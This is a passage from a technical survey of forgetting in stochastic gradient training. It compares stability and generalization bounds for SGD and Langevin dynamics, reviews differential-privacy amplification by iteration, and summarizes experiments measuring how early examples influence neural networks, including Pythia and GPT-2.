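Most of this factor comes from one wasteful estimate. The proof allows the curvature to push the runs apart with strength (β − ρ)r at every distance up to 4L/ρ, which is 40 here. At that distance the assumed push is 36, but two gradients no longer than 1 can't differ by more than 2. If we instead limit the difference between the loss gradients to the smaller of βr and 2L, Eberle's theorem replaces the exponent 180 by

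κL²(1/ρ − 1/β)/2,

which is 4.5. The table compares the two estimates for L = β = κ = 1 and mini-batches of one, assuming large n and small α.

| Weight decay ρ | Memory length, as published | Stability bound times n, as published | Memory length, sharper | Stability bound times n, sharper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁸¹ | 8 × 10¹⁵⁹ | 19,000 | 7 million |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁷ | 490 | 15,000 |
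| 0.5 | 2,600 | 570,000 | 26 | 170 |
| 1 | 16 | 68 | 4 | 16 |

With ρ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the sharper bound on stability is 0.017, even though the penalized loss can still have a curvature of −0.5. With ρ = 0.1, we would need about 70 million examples to bring the bound down to 0.1.

The exponent 4.5 cannot be improved for this class of losses, because for some of them the memory really does last that long. One example is the loss that equals −½w² for w between −1 and 1 and continues outside as straight lines, with slope 1 on the left and −1 on the right. With weight decay 0.1, the penalized loss has minima at −10 and 10, separated by a barrier of height 4.5. With added noise, a run takes time of order e^(4.5κ) to cross the barrier. Mixing between the two basins takes roughly 1,000 units of training time at κ = 1 and about 4 × 10²⁰ at κ = 10.

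Fast forgetting therefore needs strong noise, and strong noise interferes with learning. For small steps, the stationary distribution of SGLD is approximately proportional to exp(−κ × penalized empirical risk). If the unpenalized loss lies between 0 and 1 and κ = 1, the data can change the relative probability of two parameter vectors by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. On a quadratic loss with d parameters, the noise raises the average training loss by d/(2κ), which is 500 when d = 1,000 and κ = 1. Reducing this increase to 0.1 requires κ = 5,000. On a loss with ridges, a κ that large can make the memory length extremely large.

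Actual SGLD takes discrete steps, which adds a term of order √(αd) to the bound. To keep the rate 1/n, Farghly and Rebeschini need a step size α of order 1/(n²d). For 10,000 examples and a million parameters this is about 10⁻¹⁴, so one unit of training time would take 10¹⁴ steps. For dissipative losses without a gradient bound, they also prove a rate of 1/√n with step sizes of order 1/n, where the constants are again exponential in the dimension in general.

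Newer work still has exponential constants. *Zeroth-Order Langevin Dynamics for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), which studies a variant of SGLD, gives a Wasserstein contraction whose constant grows like exp(R²κ) and whose rate falls like √κ · exp(−R²κ), where R reflects the size of the non-convex region.

### What remains without noise

Zhu and colleagues also prove a time-uniform bound for plain SGD on non-convex losses. They assume that for any two parameter vectors with difference d, the difference g between their gradients satisfies

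⟨g, d⟩ ≥ m‖d‖² − K.

K measures how far the loss is from being strongly convex. For small steps, the paper's Theorem 12 bounds the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the twin runs by terms of order 1/n plus 2K/m. More data does not reduce the 2K/m term.

The residual can be too large to be informative. If we know only a gradient bound L and a weight decay rate ρ, the best choice of constants is m = ρ/2 and K = 2L²/ρ, and the residual distance is 2.8L/ρ. But runs that start at the origin stay within distance L/ρ of it if α is at most 1/ρ, so they are never more than 2L/ρ apart. The theorem is more useful for losses that are nearly convex, where K is small. Even without the residual, it gives stability of order 1/√n instead of 1/n.

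Some residual is unavoidable however large n is, because two runs that start exactly on a ridge can move to opposite sides as soon as SGD draws the differing example. *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes such a run as sitting on a fence. A tiny change in the loss surface determines which minimum it reaches. With noise, the same change only slightly shifts the probability of reaching either minimum.

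### Bounds without coupling

Other proofs compare probability densities instead of positions. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q), the average of log(p/q) under p, which is zero only if p and q are equal. Two runs on opposite sides of a ridge are far apart, but the KL divergence between their distributions is small if both runs had almost the same chance of ending up on each side.

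Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, study continuous-time Langevin dynamics with full gradients, a loss between 0 and C, and weight decay ρ. The differing example keeps adding to the KL divergence between the twin distributions, and the noise keeps reducing it. A log-Sobolev inequality, which guarantees that noise smooths out differences between densities at a minimum rate, limits the total. The expected gap is at most

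(2CL/n) · e^(4κC) · √(κ/ρ)

for any length of training. With C = L = κ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.035. At κ = 2 it is already 2.7, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1.

*Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2023) uses the same kind of contraction but replaces the entire data set. In each step, the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions shrinks by a fixed factor and then grows by an amount proportional to α. This gives a generalization bound of order 1/√n for discrete-time SGLD with a fixed step size on smooth dissipative losses. Unlike Farghly and Rebeschini's bound for this setting, it does not diverge as α goes to zero.

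For strongly convex losses, Futami and Fujisawa weight the difference between the two data sets' gradients at each past time by a factor that fades exponentially, so only late training matters. The result extends to bounded non-convex losses with weight decay, but the fading rate falls to ρe^(−8κC)/4. At κ = C = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the memory length, which is the reciprocal of this rate, is about 120,000 units of training time.

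One of the bounds of Mou and colleagues has fading weights without any such exponential factor. With training time s measured in sums of step sizes, the gap after time t is of order

√((κ/n) Σ α e^(−ρ(t−s)/2) E‖∇f‖²),

where the sum runs over past steps and ∇f excludes the penalty. They compare the trained parameters with a Gaussian distribution that does not depend on the data, namely the one that weight decay and noise would produce without any loss.

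In continuous time the argument is short. Let K(t) be the KL divergence from the distribution of the parameters at time t to this Gaussian. The gradients of the loss increase K, and weight decay and noise reduce it, so that

dK/dt ≤ −ρK + (κ/2)E‖∇R̂(w)‖².

If training starts from the Gaussian, K therefore never exceeds κL²/(2ρ). This bound equals 5 when L = κ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, which is close to the exponent 4.5 in the sharper coupling bound, but here it appears under a square root instead of in an exponential.

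A run can still depend on its early examples after the weights on their gradients have faded. In the example with minima at −10 and 10, a run with weak noise stays in its first basin for an extremely long time, while the weight on the first gradients soon vanishes. But a run stays near 10 only because the gradient of the loss counteracts weight decay. The later gradients therefore stay large, and through them the bound continues to account for which basin the run entered first.

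Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, dispense with forgetting altogether. They draw the initial parameters from a distribution ν and choose the regularization to match it, so that the stationary distribution is proportional to ν · exp(−κR̂), with R̂ the unpenalized training loss. For any Markov chain, the KL divergence from the current distribution to a stationary one never increases. It may stay constant, so the chain need not converge. Let pₜ be the distribution at time t. Writing out the divergence at time t and at the start, and canceling the normalizing constant, gives

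KL(pₜ‖ν) ≤ κ[E R̂(w₀) − E R̂(wₜ)].

The distribution of the parameters can thus move away from ν only in proportion to how much training has reduced the loss. With probability at least 1 − p over the sample, the generalization gap, averaged over the noise and measured with a loss between 0 and 1, is then at most

√((κE R̂(w₀) + log(1/p))/(2n)).

This holds at every time, for any number of parameters, and without a gradient bound.

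The table compares the three arguments for a loss between 0 and 1, with L = 1, ρ = 0.1 and n = 10,000. The last two rows turn a KL divergence into a gap using the same inequality, with p = 1%. The row for Mou and colleagues uses the continuous-time argument.

| Argument | Does it rely on forgetting? | κ = 1 | κ = 10 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | yes, the twin distributions must converge | 0.03 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷¹ |
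| Mou and colleagues | only on the pull towards a data-free Gaussian | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Harel and colleagues | no | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The bounds of Farghly and Rebeschini and of Futami and Fujisawa belong with the first row, since both require the data's influence on the distribution to fade. They also have exponentially large constants in general. Bounds that don't require this fading have a slower rate in n, 1/√n instead of 1/n, but at any realistic noise level this matters far less than the constants.

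The result of Harel and colleagues requires an explicit stationary distribution, which they have for continuous time and noise of equal strength in all directions. SGD's sampling noise varies in strength between directions and can be absent in some. The noise must also be strong enough that κ is at most of order n. At κ = n, an initial loss of 0.7 gives a bound of about 0.59.

Whether a model can learn with that much noise depends on the problem. In linear regression with d parameters, Harel and colleagues find that the noise does little harm if κ is much larger than d, and that the bound is small if κ is much smaller than n. They also trained overparameterized networks on small two-class problems, including versions of MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers. At suitable noise levels, the training error plus the bound was below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing, though the bounds were far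 from tight.

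## What the final weights reveal about early examples

Contraction makes an early example's effect on the final weights very small, but even a small effect can reveal the example. In the guessing example with α = 0.01, the example that SGD used 1,000 steps before the end enters w with a coefficient of about 0.0000004. Anyone who knows all the other examples can subtract their contributions from w, divide by this coefficient and recover the example exactly. To prevent this, training has to add noise that is large compared with the effect.

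Someone who doesn't know the other examples learns much less, because those examples act as noise. Mutual information suits this case because it averages over the other examples, while differential privacy covers someone who knows them by taking the worst case over them. Both measures also bound the generalization gap.

### Mutual information and differential privacy

The mutual information I(w; zᵢ) measures how much, on average, the final parameters w reveal about one example zᵢ. It is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of w and zᵢ and the distribution they would have if they were independent. In the guessing example with Gaussian data and one long pass, the mutual information is about 0.01 for the last example and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for the one used 1,000 steps earlier.

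Wang, Gao and Calmon (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels*, start from a known bound. For a loss between 0 and M it reads

size of the expected gap ≤ (M/n) Σᵢ √(I(w; zᵢ)/2).

The expected loss of w on zᵢ and its expected loss on a fresh example are both averages of f(w; z), but w and z are dependent in the first and independent in the second. These averages differ by at most M times the total variation distance between the two joint distributions of (w, z), which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. This distance is at most √(I(w; zᵢ)/2).

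A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and every set O of possible outcomes,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Replacing one person's record changes the probability that the released model has any given property by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* calls ε ≈ 0.1 a common choice, with δ far below 1/n.

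For a loss between 0 and M, the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy bounds uniform stability by M(e^ε − 1 + δ). Applying the definition to both orderings of the two datasets improves the bound to M(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.05M at ε = 0.1 and 0.46M at ε = 1 when δ is tiny. Privacy therefore implies stability, but stability does not imply privacy. SGD without noise has a uniform stability of at most 2L²/(γn) on strongly convex losses, but it can still reveal a training example exactly, as the guessing example shows.

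### How each noisy step removes information

If SGD uses each example only once, the final parameters can contain information about the example from step t only through wₜ, because later steps use other examples and fresh noise. By the data processing inequality, these later steps cannot increase the mutual information between that example and the parameters. Under a strong data processing inequality, each later step multiplies the remaining information by at most some factor q below 1.

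This q has little to do with the contraction factor of the update. It depends on how much the noise makes two runs overlap. Let the noise on the gradient have standard deviation s in every coordinate, so that the noise on the parameters has standard deviation αs, and let the parameters stay in a set of diameter D. Just before the noise arrives, two runs are at most D + 2αL apart. For Gaussian noise, this gives

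q = 1 − 2Φ̄((D + 2αL)/(2αs)),

where Φ̄(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. If the set is unbounded, two runs can be so far apart that the noise hides nothing, and q = 1.

The theorem of Wang and colleagues combines this decay with a bound on what a single step reveals. In its tightest version, the expected gap is at most

(M/(ns)) Σₜ Vₜ q^(T−t),

where Vₜ is the average distance between one example's gradient and the mean gradient at step t. Without the factor q, a pass with batches of one would give a bound of about MV/s if every Vₜ is close to V, and this doesn't improve with more data. With q fixed below 1, the sum converges and the bound is of order 1/n.

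The difficulty is that q is close to 1 unless the noise is enormous.

| Ratio (D + 2αL)/(αs) | Factor q | Steps to halve the information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.954 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 260 |
| 10 | 0.9999994 | 1.2 million |
| 20 | 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 5 × 10²² |

With D = L = 1, α = 0.01 and s = 10, the ratio is 10.2 and the guaranteed halving takes about two million steps. With these values in 100 dimensions, the noise added in a single step already has a typical length of 1, equal to the diameter of the whole set.

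Strong convexity does not appear in q. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the runs are as far apart as the set permits before every step, and so it holds for any loss with bounded gradients, convex or not. Asoodeh, Diaz and Calmon (2020), in *Privacy Amplification of Iterative Algorithms via Contraction Coefficients*, apply the same idea to differential privacy and do include the contraction factor. For one parameter, an interval of length D and Laplace noise of scale v on the gradient, the example from step t has

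δ = [1 − e^(ε/2 − L/v)] · [1 − e^(ε/2 − cD/(2αv))]^(n−t),

with negative brackets counted as zero. Here c = √(1 − 2αβγ/(β+γ)), the looser contraction factor with the root. Strong convexity only reduces D to cD. For ε = D = L = β = v = 1 and α = 0.5, each later step multiplies δ by 0.39 without strong convexity and by 0.36 with γ = 0.1. Nearly all of the protection comes from the noise.

The experiments of Wang and colleagues do not test the decay, because they used SGLD, which returns to the same examples many times, and a version of the bound with no factor q. In one experiment, the researchers changed up to 75% of the labels on 5,000 training images and trained networks until they fitted every label. Both the generalization gap and the bound rose with the share of wrong labels.

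The values of the bound were far too large to guarantee anything. In the comparison of networks of different widths, the bound had to be multiplied by 0.0007 to 0.0009 to plot it beside the gap. The bound was more useful for ranking networks by their gap. Across 27 networks trained on MNIST digits, the rank correlation between bound and gap was 0.50, so the bound put about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.45. These results support the gradient variance as a predictor of the gap, but they are not evidence that the networks forgot early examples.

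This version has no decay because it covers any output computed from the whole sequence of iterates. That output could include every iterate, wₜ among them, and later noise can't remove what wₜ reveals. Later noise helps only if the intermediate iterates stay secret.

### Privacy amplification by iteration

*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* shows how much that secrecy is worth for convex losses. It measures privacy with the Rényi divergence of order a > 1,

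D_a(P‖Q) = (1/(a − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^a],

which tends to the KL divergence as a approaches 1. For two Gaussians with standard deviation αs and centers a distance d apart, it equals ad²/(2α²s²). Call the largest possible divergence between the final parameters of the twin runs the privacy cost of the example in which their data differ.

Suppose SGD makes one pass in a fixed order with a step size of at most 2/β and releases only the final parameters. The twin runs have the same distribution until step t, when they use the differing example and move at most 2αL apart. If this is the last step, only one round of noise masks the whole distance, and the privacy loss is 2aL²/s². Noise from any later steps masks part of the distance.

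The proof keeps track of a shift z. The z-shifted divergence is the smallest divergence attainable after moving every outcome of one run by at most z. Two rules govern it:

- A shared non-expansive step cannot increase it, because points that were within z of each other remain so.
- A round of noise lets us lower z by u at a cost of au²/(2α²s²).

At step t the shift is 2αL and the divergence is zero. From there to the end, SGD adds noise k = n − t + 1 times. Because the cost of lowering z grows with the square of u, it is cheapest to spread the reduction evenly, with u = 2αL/k each time. The total is

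k · a(2αL/k)²/(2α²s²) = 2aL²/(s²(n − t + 1)).

The bound on what the final weights reveal is thus only 1/n as large for the first example as for the last. (The informal theorem in the paper's introduction omits the square on the distance, but the full theorem includes it.) The bound is exact if the later steps leave the distance unchanged, because k rounds of noise then add up to one Gaussian with variance kα²s², and the distance to be masked is still 2αL.

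If each step also contracts by a factor c below 1, the shift shrinks by itself. A later version of the argument, from Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, allows for this, and choosing the reductions optimally gives a cost of

(2aL²/s²) · c^(2(n−t)) · (1 − c²)/(1 − c^(2(n−t+1))).

As c approaches 1, this becomes the convex formula. The table converts the results of both formulas to ε for δ = 10⁻⁶, with L = 1, s = 10 and n = 100,000. In the strongly convex column, α = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, so the memory length is 10,000 steps.

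| Steps after the example | ε, convex | ε, strongly convex |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 99,999 | 0.003 | 0.0000007 |

For the first hundred steps or so, almost all the protection comes from accumulated noise. After about one memory length, contraction becomes the main source. Contraction also shrinks the old noise, so the total noise in the final parameters levels off while the example's effect keeps falling. The noise that provides this privacy also adds about αs²/4 = 0.025 to the excess risk for each parameter of a quadratic loss.

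The privacy bounds also limit the generalization gap. At a = 1, the KL divergence for convex losses is at most 2L²/(s²k), so the total variation distance is at most L/(s√k). Averaging over all positions bounds the expected gap by 2ML/(s√n), or 0.0006 in this example with M = 1. The last few examples are poorly protected, which hardly affects this average but may matter to the people who supplied them.

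One way to protect the late examples is to finish training on public data, which need no protection. With m public examples at the end, the noise can be smaller by a factor of about √m for the same guarantee. Another is to stop at a random step, which limits every example's privacy loss to at most 4aL² log n/(s²n) if the noise is large enough.

The algorithm in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, Koren and Talwar, 2020) increases the batch size towards the end of training. In a batch of b, one example can move the parameters by at most 2αL/b, so the final weights reveal at most 2αL²/(s²b²k) about it. If b is proportional to 1/√k, this limit is the same for every example. Under a mild smoothness condition, the algorithm needs only one pass over the data and achieves the best possible order of excess risk for a private algorithm. When the number of parameters is at most of order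 n, that order is 1/√n, the same as without privacy.

None of this requires the order of the examples to be random or secret. The older approach, privacy amplification by sampling, relies on an outsider not knowing which examples SGD used at each step. This secrecy is hard to ensure when the data are on many people's devices and the training server contacts them over a network others can observe.

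### When further training costs no more privacy

If SGD keeps drawing from the same n examples, older analyses give a privacy cost of order aL²T/(n²s²), which grows for as long as training continues. Altschuler and Talwar prove that the growth stops. For smooth convex losses on a set of diameter D, with random batches and enough noise, the cost is of order

(aL²/(n²s²)) · min(T, Dn/(αL)).

At the threshold, the twin runs can be at opposite ends of the set, as far apart as possible. The expected distance between them grows by up to 2αL/n per step, so reaching this point takes about Dn/(αL) steps. With D = L = 1 and α = 0.01, that is about 100 epochs, whatever the size of the data set.

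To prove the upper bound, Altschuler and Talwar consider only the last R steps and assume that the two runs are a distance D apart when those steps begin. They divide the noise in each step into two parts. One part hides the differing example whenever SGD draws it during these steps, which adds a total privacy loss of order aL²R/(n²s²). The other part hides the initial distance, which adds a loss of order aD²/(α²s²R). The two losses are equal when R is Dn/(αL), and the resulting bound does not depend on any earlier steps.

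The plateau occurs for some losses, so it is not an artifact of the proof. Suppose every loss is zero in both data sets, except that the differing example has a linear loss in one of them. The run with only zero losses is then a symmetric random walk on an interval, and the other run is the same walk with a slight drift. Their endpoints are as distinguishable as the upper bound permits, up to a constant factor.

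Strong convexity lowers the threshold to about one memory length, 1/(αγ), up to logarithmic factors, and the set no longer has to be bounded. At α = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the threshold is about 1,000 steps, ignoring the logarithmic factors, instead of a million.

Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, sharpen the strongly convex result by replacing the diameter D with a bound on the actual distance between the runs. For full gradients, this is the bound from the proof of Theorem 3.9 of Hardt and colleagues, which levels off at 2L/(γn). For a quadratic loss with curvature γ in every direction, the long-run noise in each parameter has variance of about αs²/(2γ). A distance of 2L/(γn) then costs

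4aL²/(αγn²s²),

which is the cost of a few memory lengths of training, with no logarithms at all.

Smaller steps delay the plateau and raise its level, because with the same s they also add less noise to the parameters. If α falls like t^(−r) for some r between 0 and 1, the bound for convex losses never levels off, but after the threshold it grows like Tʳ instead of T. For SGD with a fixed order, the bound has an extra term of order aL²/(s²b²), because the differing example may be in the last batch.

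*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) extends the plateau to methods that never compute a gradient. These methods estimate the slope by evaluating the loss at slightly different parameters, which saves memory when fine-tuning large language models. They usually add noise only along the random directions they have tried, which can't hide a difference in any other direction. The paper's method also adds a little noise in all directions. For smooth convex losses, the plateau then begins after a number of steps proportional to n√d/K, for d parameters and K directions per step. With a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000, so the plateau may begin very late. Trying more directions per step lowers the privacy loss at the plateau, but this benefit doesn't appear in an analysis that assumes every iterate is public.

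### Averaged iterates

Averaging the iterates recovers the accuracy that a constant step size loses, with little extra computation, but it can weaken privacy. Feldman and colleagues show that the average can reveal a great deal about the examples even when the noise is enough to protect the last iterate well.

For example, suppose a single parameter w starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 1, with α = L = 1 and s = 0.1. The first example has either the loss −w or no loss, and every later example has the loss w. With the loss −w, the first step moves w close to 1, and the next few steps return it to 0. Without it, w stays near 0 throughout. The final value is almost always 0 in both cases, but n times the average is close to 1 with the loss −w and close to 0 without it. The average therefore reveals which loss the first example had.

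Here the later steps push w so firmly against the boundary that projection removes their noise, so the average contains little noise to hide the early jump. Averaging does much less harm for quadratic losses without a boundary. After a long pass, the leakage for every example except those near the end is about 2aL²/(s²n). This is far less than the leakage for the last example without averaging, and far more than the leakage for the first example with strong contraction.

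### Non-convex losses

If a loss isn't convex, hiding the intermediate iterates may add no privacy. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructs a loss for which the final parameter reveals as much as the entire sequence of iterates. The gradient splits the parameter w into two parts. The tens and higher digits store the accumulated evidence that the differing example is in the data, and the remainder holds the latest noisy update. At every step, the gradient rounds w to separate the parts, calculates how strongly the remainder indicates that the example is present, adds the result to the stored total and clears the remainder.

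Private training limits the length of each example's gradient, so the construction spreads this correction over about ten billion examples. Annamalai ran the training 5,000 times on each of two data sets that differed in one example. At ε = 1, 2, 4 and 10, the privacy loss estimated from the final parameter matched the theoretical value for publishing every iterate.

Chien and Li prove that the privacy loss also levels off for smooth non-convex loss functions on a bounded set, even though a step can now multiply distances by up to c = 1 + αβ and the runs may therefore move apart between rounds of noise. Noise added over several steps can still hide the distance between the runs, but each step's noise hides less of the original distance than the noise from the step before.

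The two results are compatible because Annamalai's gradient rounds w, which makes it discontinuous. Rounding restores the stored digits each time noise is added. Chien and Li require the gradient to be continuous, at least in the sense that ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ is at most a constant times a positive power of ‖u − v‖. Nearby parameters then get similar updates, so noise that blurs w also blurs any information the gradient could store there. They also need the bounded set, which limits how many distinguishable values w can hold, a limit that Annamalai's construction does not have.

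For non-convex losses, the plateau can be too high to be useful. The table uses full gradients with D = L = β = 1, α = 0.01, s = 10 and n = 10,000. Adding up the contributions of all the steps gives 2aL²T/(n²s²), and the last column shows when this sum reaches the plateau.

| Argument | Cost at the plateau | Steps until it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of the last step alone | 50a | 250 billion |
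| Smooth, non-convex (Chien and Li) | about a | 5 billion |
| Smooth, convex (Altschuler and Talwar) | of order 0.0001a | about a million |

A privacy loss of a corresponds to ε = 8.4 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which is weak protection. The plateau falls as n grows in the convex case, but in the non-convex case it approaches roughly aβD²/(αs²) however many examples there are, because the proof has to assume that the runs have reached opposite ends of the set.

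Researchers don't yet know whether the losses of ordinary neural networks behave more like Annamalai's construction or more like convex losses. They have audited privately trained networks by testing how well someone who sees the final parameters can tell which of two data sets, differing in one example, was used for training. The measured leakage has usually been smaller than the guarantee for public iterates allows. But in two audits that Annamalai cites, where every step used the whole data set, the leakage came close to that limit.

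## Measurements of forgetting in neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks use the word "forgetting" for three different effects:

- Two slightly different runs come together as they continue on the same data.
- An example's influence on the final model fades as training goes on.
- The loss on an example falls when the model trains on it and later rises again.

The stability proofs rely only on the first. They require that shared steps shrink the distance between the twin runs, wherever the runs are.

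Once two training runs reach the same parameters, an example that only one of them used has no influence left, and its loss is the same in both. But an example can also lose all influence on the predictions while the parameters stay far apart, for instance because the hidden units are in a different order.

The loss on a single example is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on what the model learns from other data. In the guessing example, if w is still moving towards a mean close to z, the loss on z keeps falling long after the influence of z has gone. With the loss −zw, which has no curvature, other examples can move w in a direction that raises the loss on z, while the difference z made to w stays the same. A useful measurement therefore needs a comparison with data the model did not train on, or with a run that did not include the example.

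### Twin runs

The paper that introduced the twin-run argument for SGD also reports experiments on neural networks. The researchers replaced one random training example, trained on the original and altered data sets with the same random seed, and measured the distance between the two networks' parameters every 100 steps. They used image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a recurrent language model. The distance grew more slowly than the number of steps, although the non-convex theory allows exponential growth, and it often rose with the generalization gap. When SGD used the replaced example at the first step, the distance could grow much faster, most clearly on ImageNet.

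So the bounds were pessimistic, but contraction doesn't explain the slow growth well. A difference introduced at the first step had the largest effect, whereas contraction would have made that effect the smallest.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, perturb the parameters rather than the data. They train a network up to some step, copy it, and add a small perturbation to one copy. They then train both copies on the same batches with the same random choices, so every step after the perturbation is a shared step.

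Their main measure is the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the training loss on the straight line between the two final networks exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses at its ends. A convex loss never has a barrier, so if the barrier is positive, the loss is not convex on any convex region containing both networks.

In a ResNet-20 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, perturbing the initial weights by only 0.01% of their size led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight was enough. After 0.5% of training, the same perturbations led to much smaller barriers. After half of training, only perturbations about 10% as large as the initial weights led to any barrier. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the runs had probably learned different functions.

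The absence of a barrier is much weaker evidence of forgetting than contraction would be. It suggests that both runs ended in the same low-loss region, but they need not have moved closer together on the way. In the ResNet-20 experiments, the distance between the runs was negligible at first and grew during training, though not exponentially. When perturbations of different sizes were applied at the same time in training, their curves were nearly indistinguishable. In a linear system, a perturbation ten times as large would leave a difference ten times as large. Small differences seem to grow quickly to a level that hardly depends on their original size.

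A larger batch, a shallower and wider network, and a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the step size rises gradually) made the runs more stable. Perturbations at the start still caused barriers even when the wide network was combined with a long warm-up. Adam and weight decay made the runs less stable. The result for weight decay is surprising because weight decay adds curvature in every direction. Kwok and colleagues suspect that it changes how sharply the loss curves along the path.

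Pre-trained networks were generally far more stable, but longer pre-training didn't always help. The researchers fine-tuned BERT language models from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of five language tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers.

A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearby runs separate. It is the average rate of change of the logarithm of a small distance, so it is negative if the runs converge and positive if they separate. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) uses it for whole training runs, including those that have not reached a minimum. Results from small networks go in both directions:

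- In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), runs that start 10⁻⁸ apart separate exponentially for about 30 epochs at a step size of 10. If they end up a distance of about 1 apart, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.8 per epoch.
- *On the weight dynamics of learning networks* (2024) uses a step size of 0.00003 and 733,333 steps per run. Networks with initial weights from a wide range had strongly negative exponents.

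These networks differ in more than their step size, but the contrast is consistent with the quadratic case, where the distance can grow once α exceeds 2/β.

Two networks with identical weights can also separate on the next step if their optimizers are in different states. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) lists what carries history from one step to the next, including momentum, Adam's running averages, the running statistics in batch normalization and the order of the data. A clean twin-run test has to copy all of these. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also suggest swapping two batches and measuring the effect. In the guessing example, using z₁ before z₂ instead of after it changes w by α²(z₂ − z₁), and each later step multiplies this change by 1 − α. On a loss with several basins, the same swap can have a permanent effect.

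### Influence along the training path

Repeating a large training run without each example in turn takes far too much computation, so researchers estimate each example's influence from a single run. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) ask how the loss on a validation example v would change if example z had been left out of step s and the data at every other step had stayed the same.

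Let g be the gradient of the loss on z at step s. Leaving z out changes the parameters by αₛg. Every later step uses the same batch in both runs, so to first order step k multiplies the difference by I − αₖHₖ, where Hₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of that batch's loss at the current parameters. At the end, the gradient on v converts the remaining difference into a change in loss:

change in loss on v ≈ αₛ ∇f(w_T; v)ᵀ (I − α_T H_T) ⋯ (I − αₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) g.

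These are the same factors as for quadratic losses, except that the matrix now changes from step to step. For strongly convex losses and small enough steps, the difference would again shrink geometrically. But a neural network's loss can have directions of negative curvature, and the difference grows in those directions.

To make the product practical to compute, Wang and colleagues replace Hₖ with the sum of ggᵀ over the gradients g in the batch. They also compress the gradients and treat each layer separately. With this replacement, a later example reduces the influence of z only to the extent that their gradients overlap. For example, an early text about quantum computing loses influence if many similar texts follow it.

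But a sum of terms ggᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. Unless the steps are very large, each factor can only shrink the difference between two runs or leave it unchanged, so the method builds some forgetting into its estimate and cannot detect runs moving apart.

The researchers checked the estimates against retraining, using a small network on MNIST digits. They left out an example either in the last epoch only or in all epochs, and in both cases the estimates ranked the examples much as retraining did. Neither test isolates examples that SGD used only early in training.

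They then applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. Influence on the validation loss, divided by the step size, went through three phases:

- Examples from a brief period at the start, less than 4% of training, had very high influence on the final model.
- Examples from the long phase that followed had much lower influence.
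- After that, influence rose gradually, and the later an example came, the more it mattered.

If gradients were all about the same size and every step shrank the influence of earlier examples by the same factor, examples seen later in training would have steadily more influence. Only the last of these phases would then exist.

Gradients are much larger at the start of training, so each example has a larger initial effect. They then shrink quickly, which slows the forgetting. In the approximation with ggᵀ, the rate of forgetting depends on the square of the later gradients, so halving them cuts the rate to a quarter. The earliest examples lose much of their influence, but they start with so much that they still end with more than the later ones. Examples from the middle phase start with ordinary gradients and are then steadily forgotten over a long period.

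The same pattern appeared when researchers trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three epochs and tested it on an exact copy of one training example. After the second and third epochs, the original was the most influential example, as expected. After the first epoch, a related text was more influential because the original had appeared during the low-influence phase.

A training experiment supports the idea that the early phase is important. The researchers selected batches whose gradients agreed with those on validation data. Doing this only in the initial phase gave about half the benefit of doing it throughout training. Doing it in the first 2,000 steps and again after step 20,000 gave nearly the full benefit with less than a fifth of the extra computation.

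The influence scores for single early examples deserve more caution. Dividing by the step size hides how small the steps are during warm-up, and the method treats Adam as if it were SGD. The calculation also assumes that the effect of leaving out an example stays small and proportional to the example's gradient. This proportionality failed in Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiments, where the first 0.5% of training was by far the most sensitive period.

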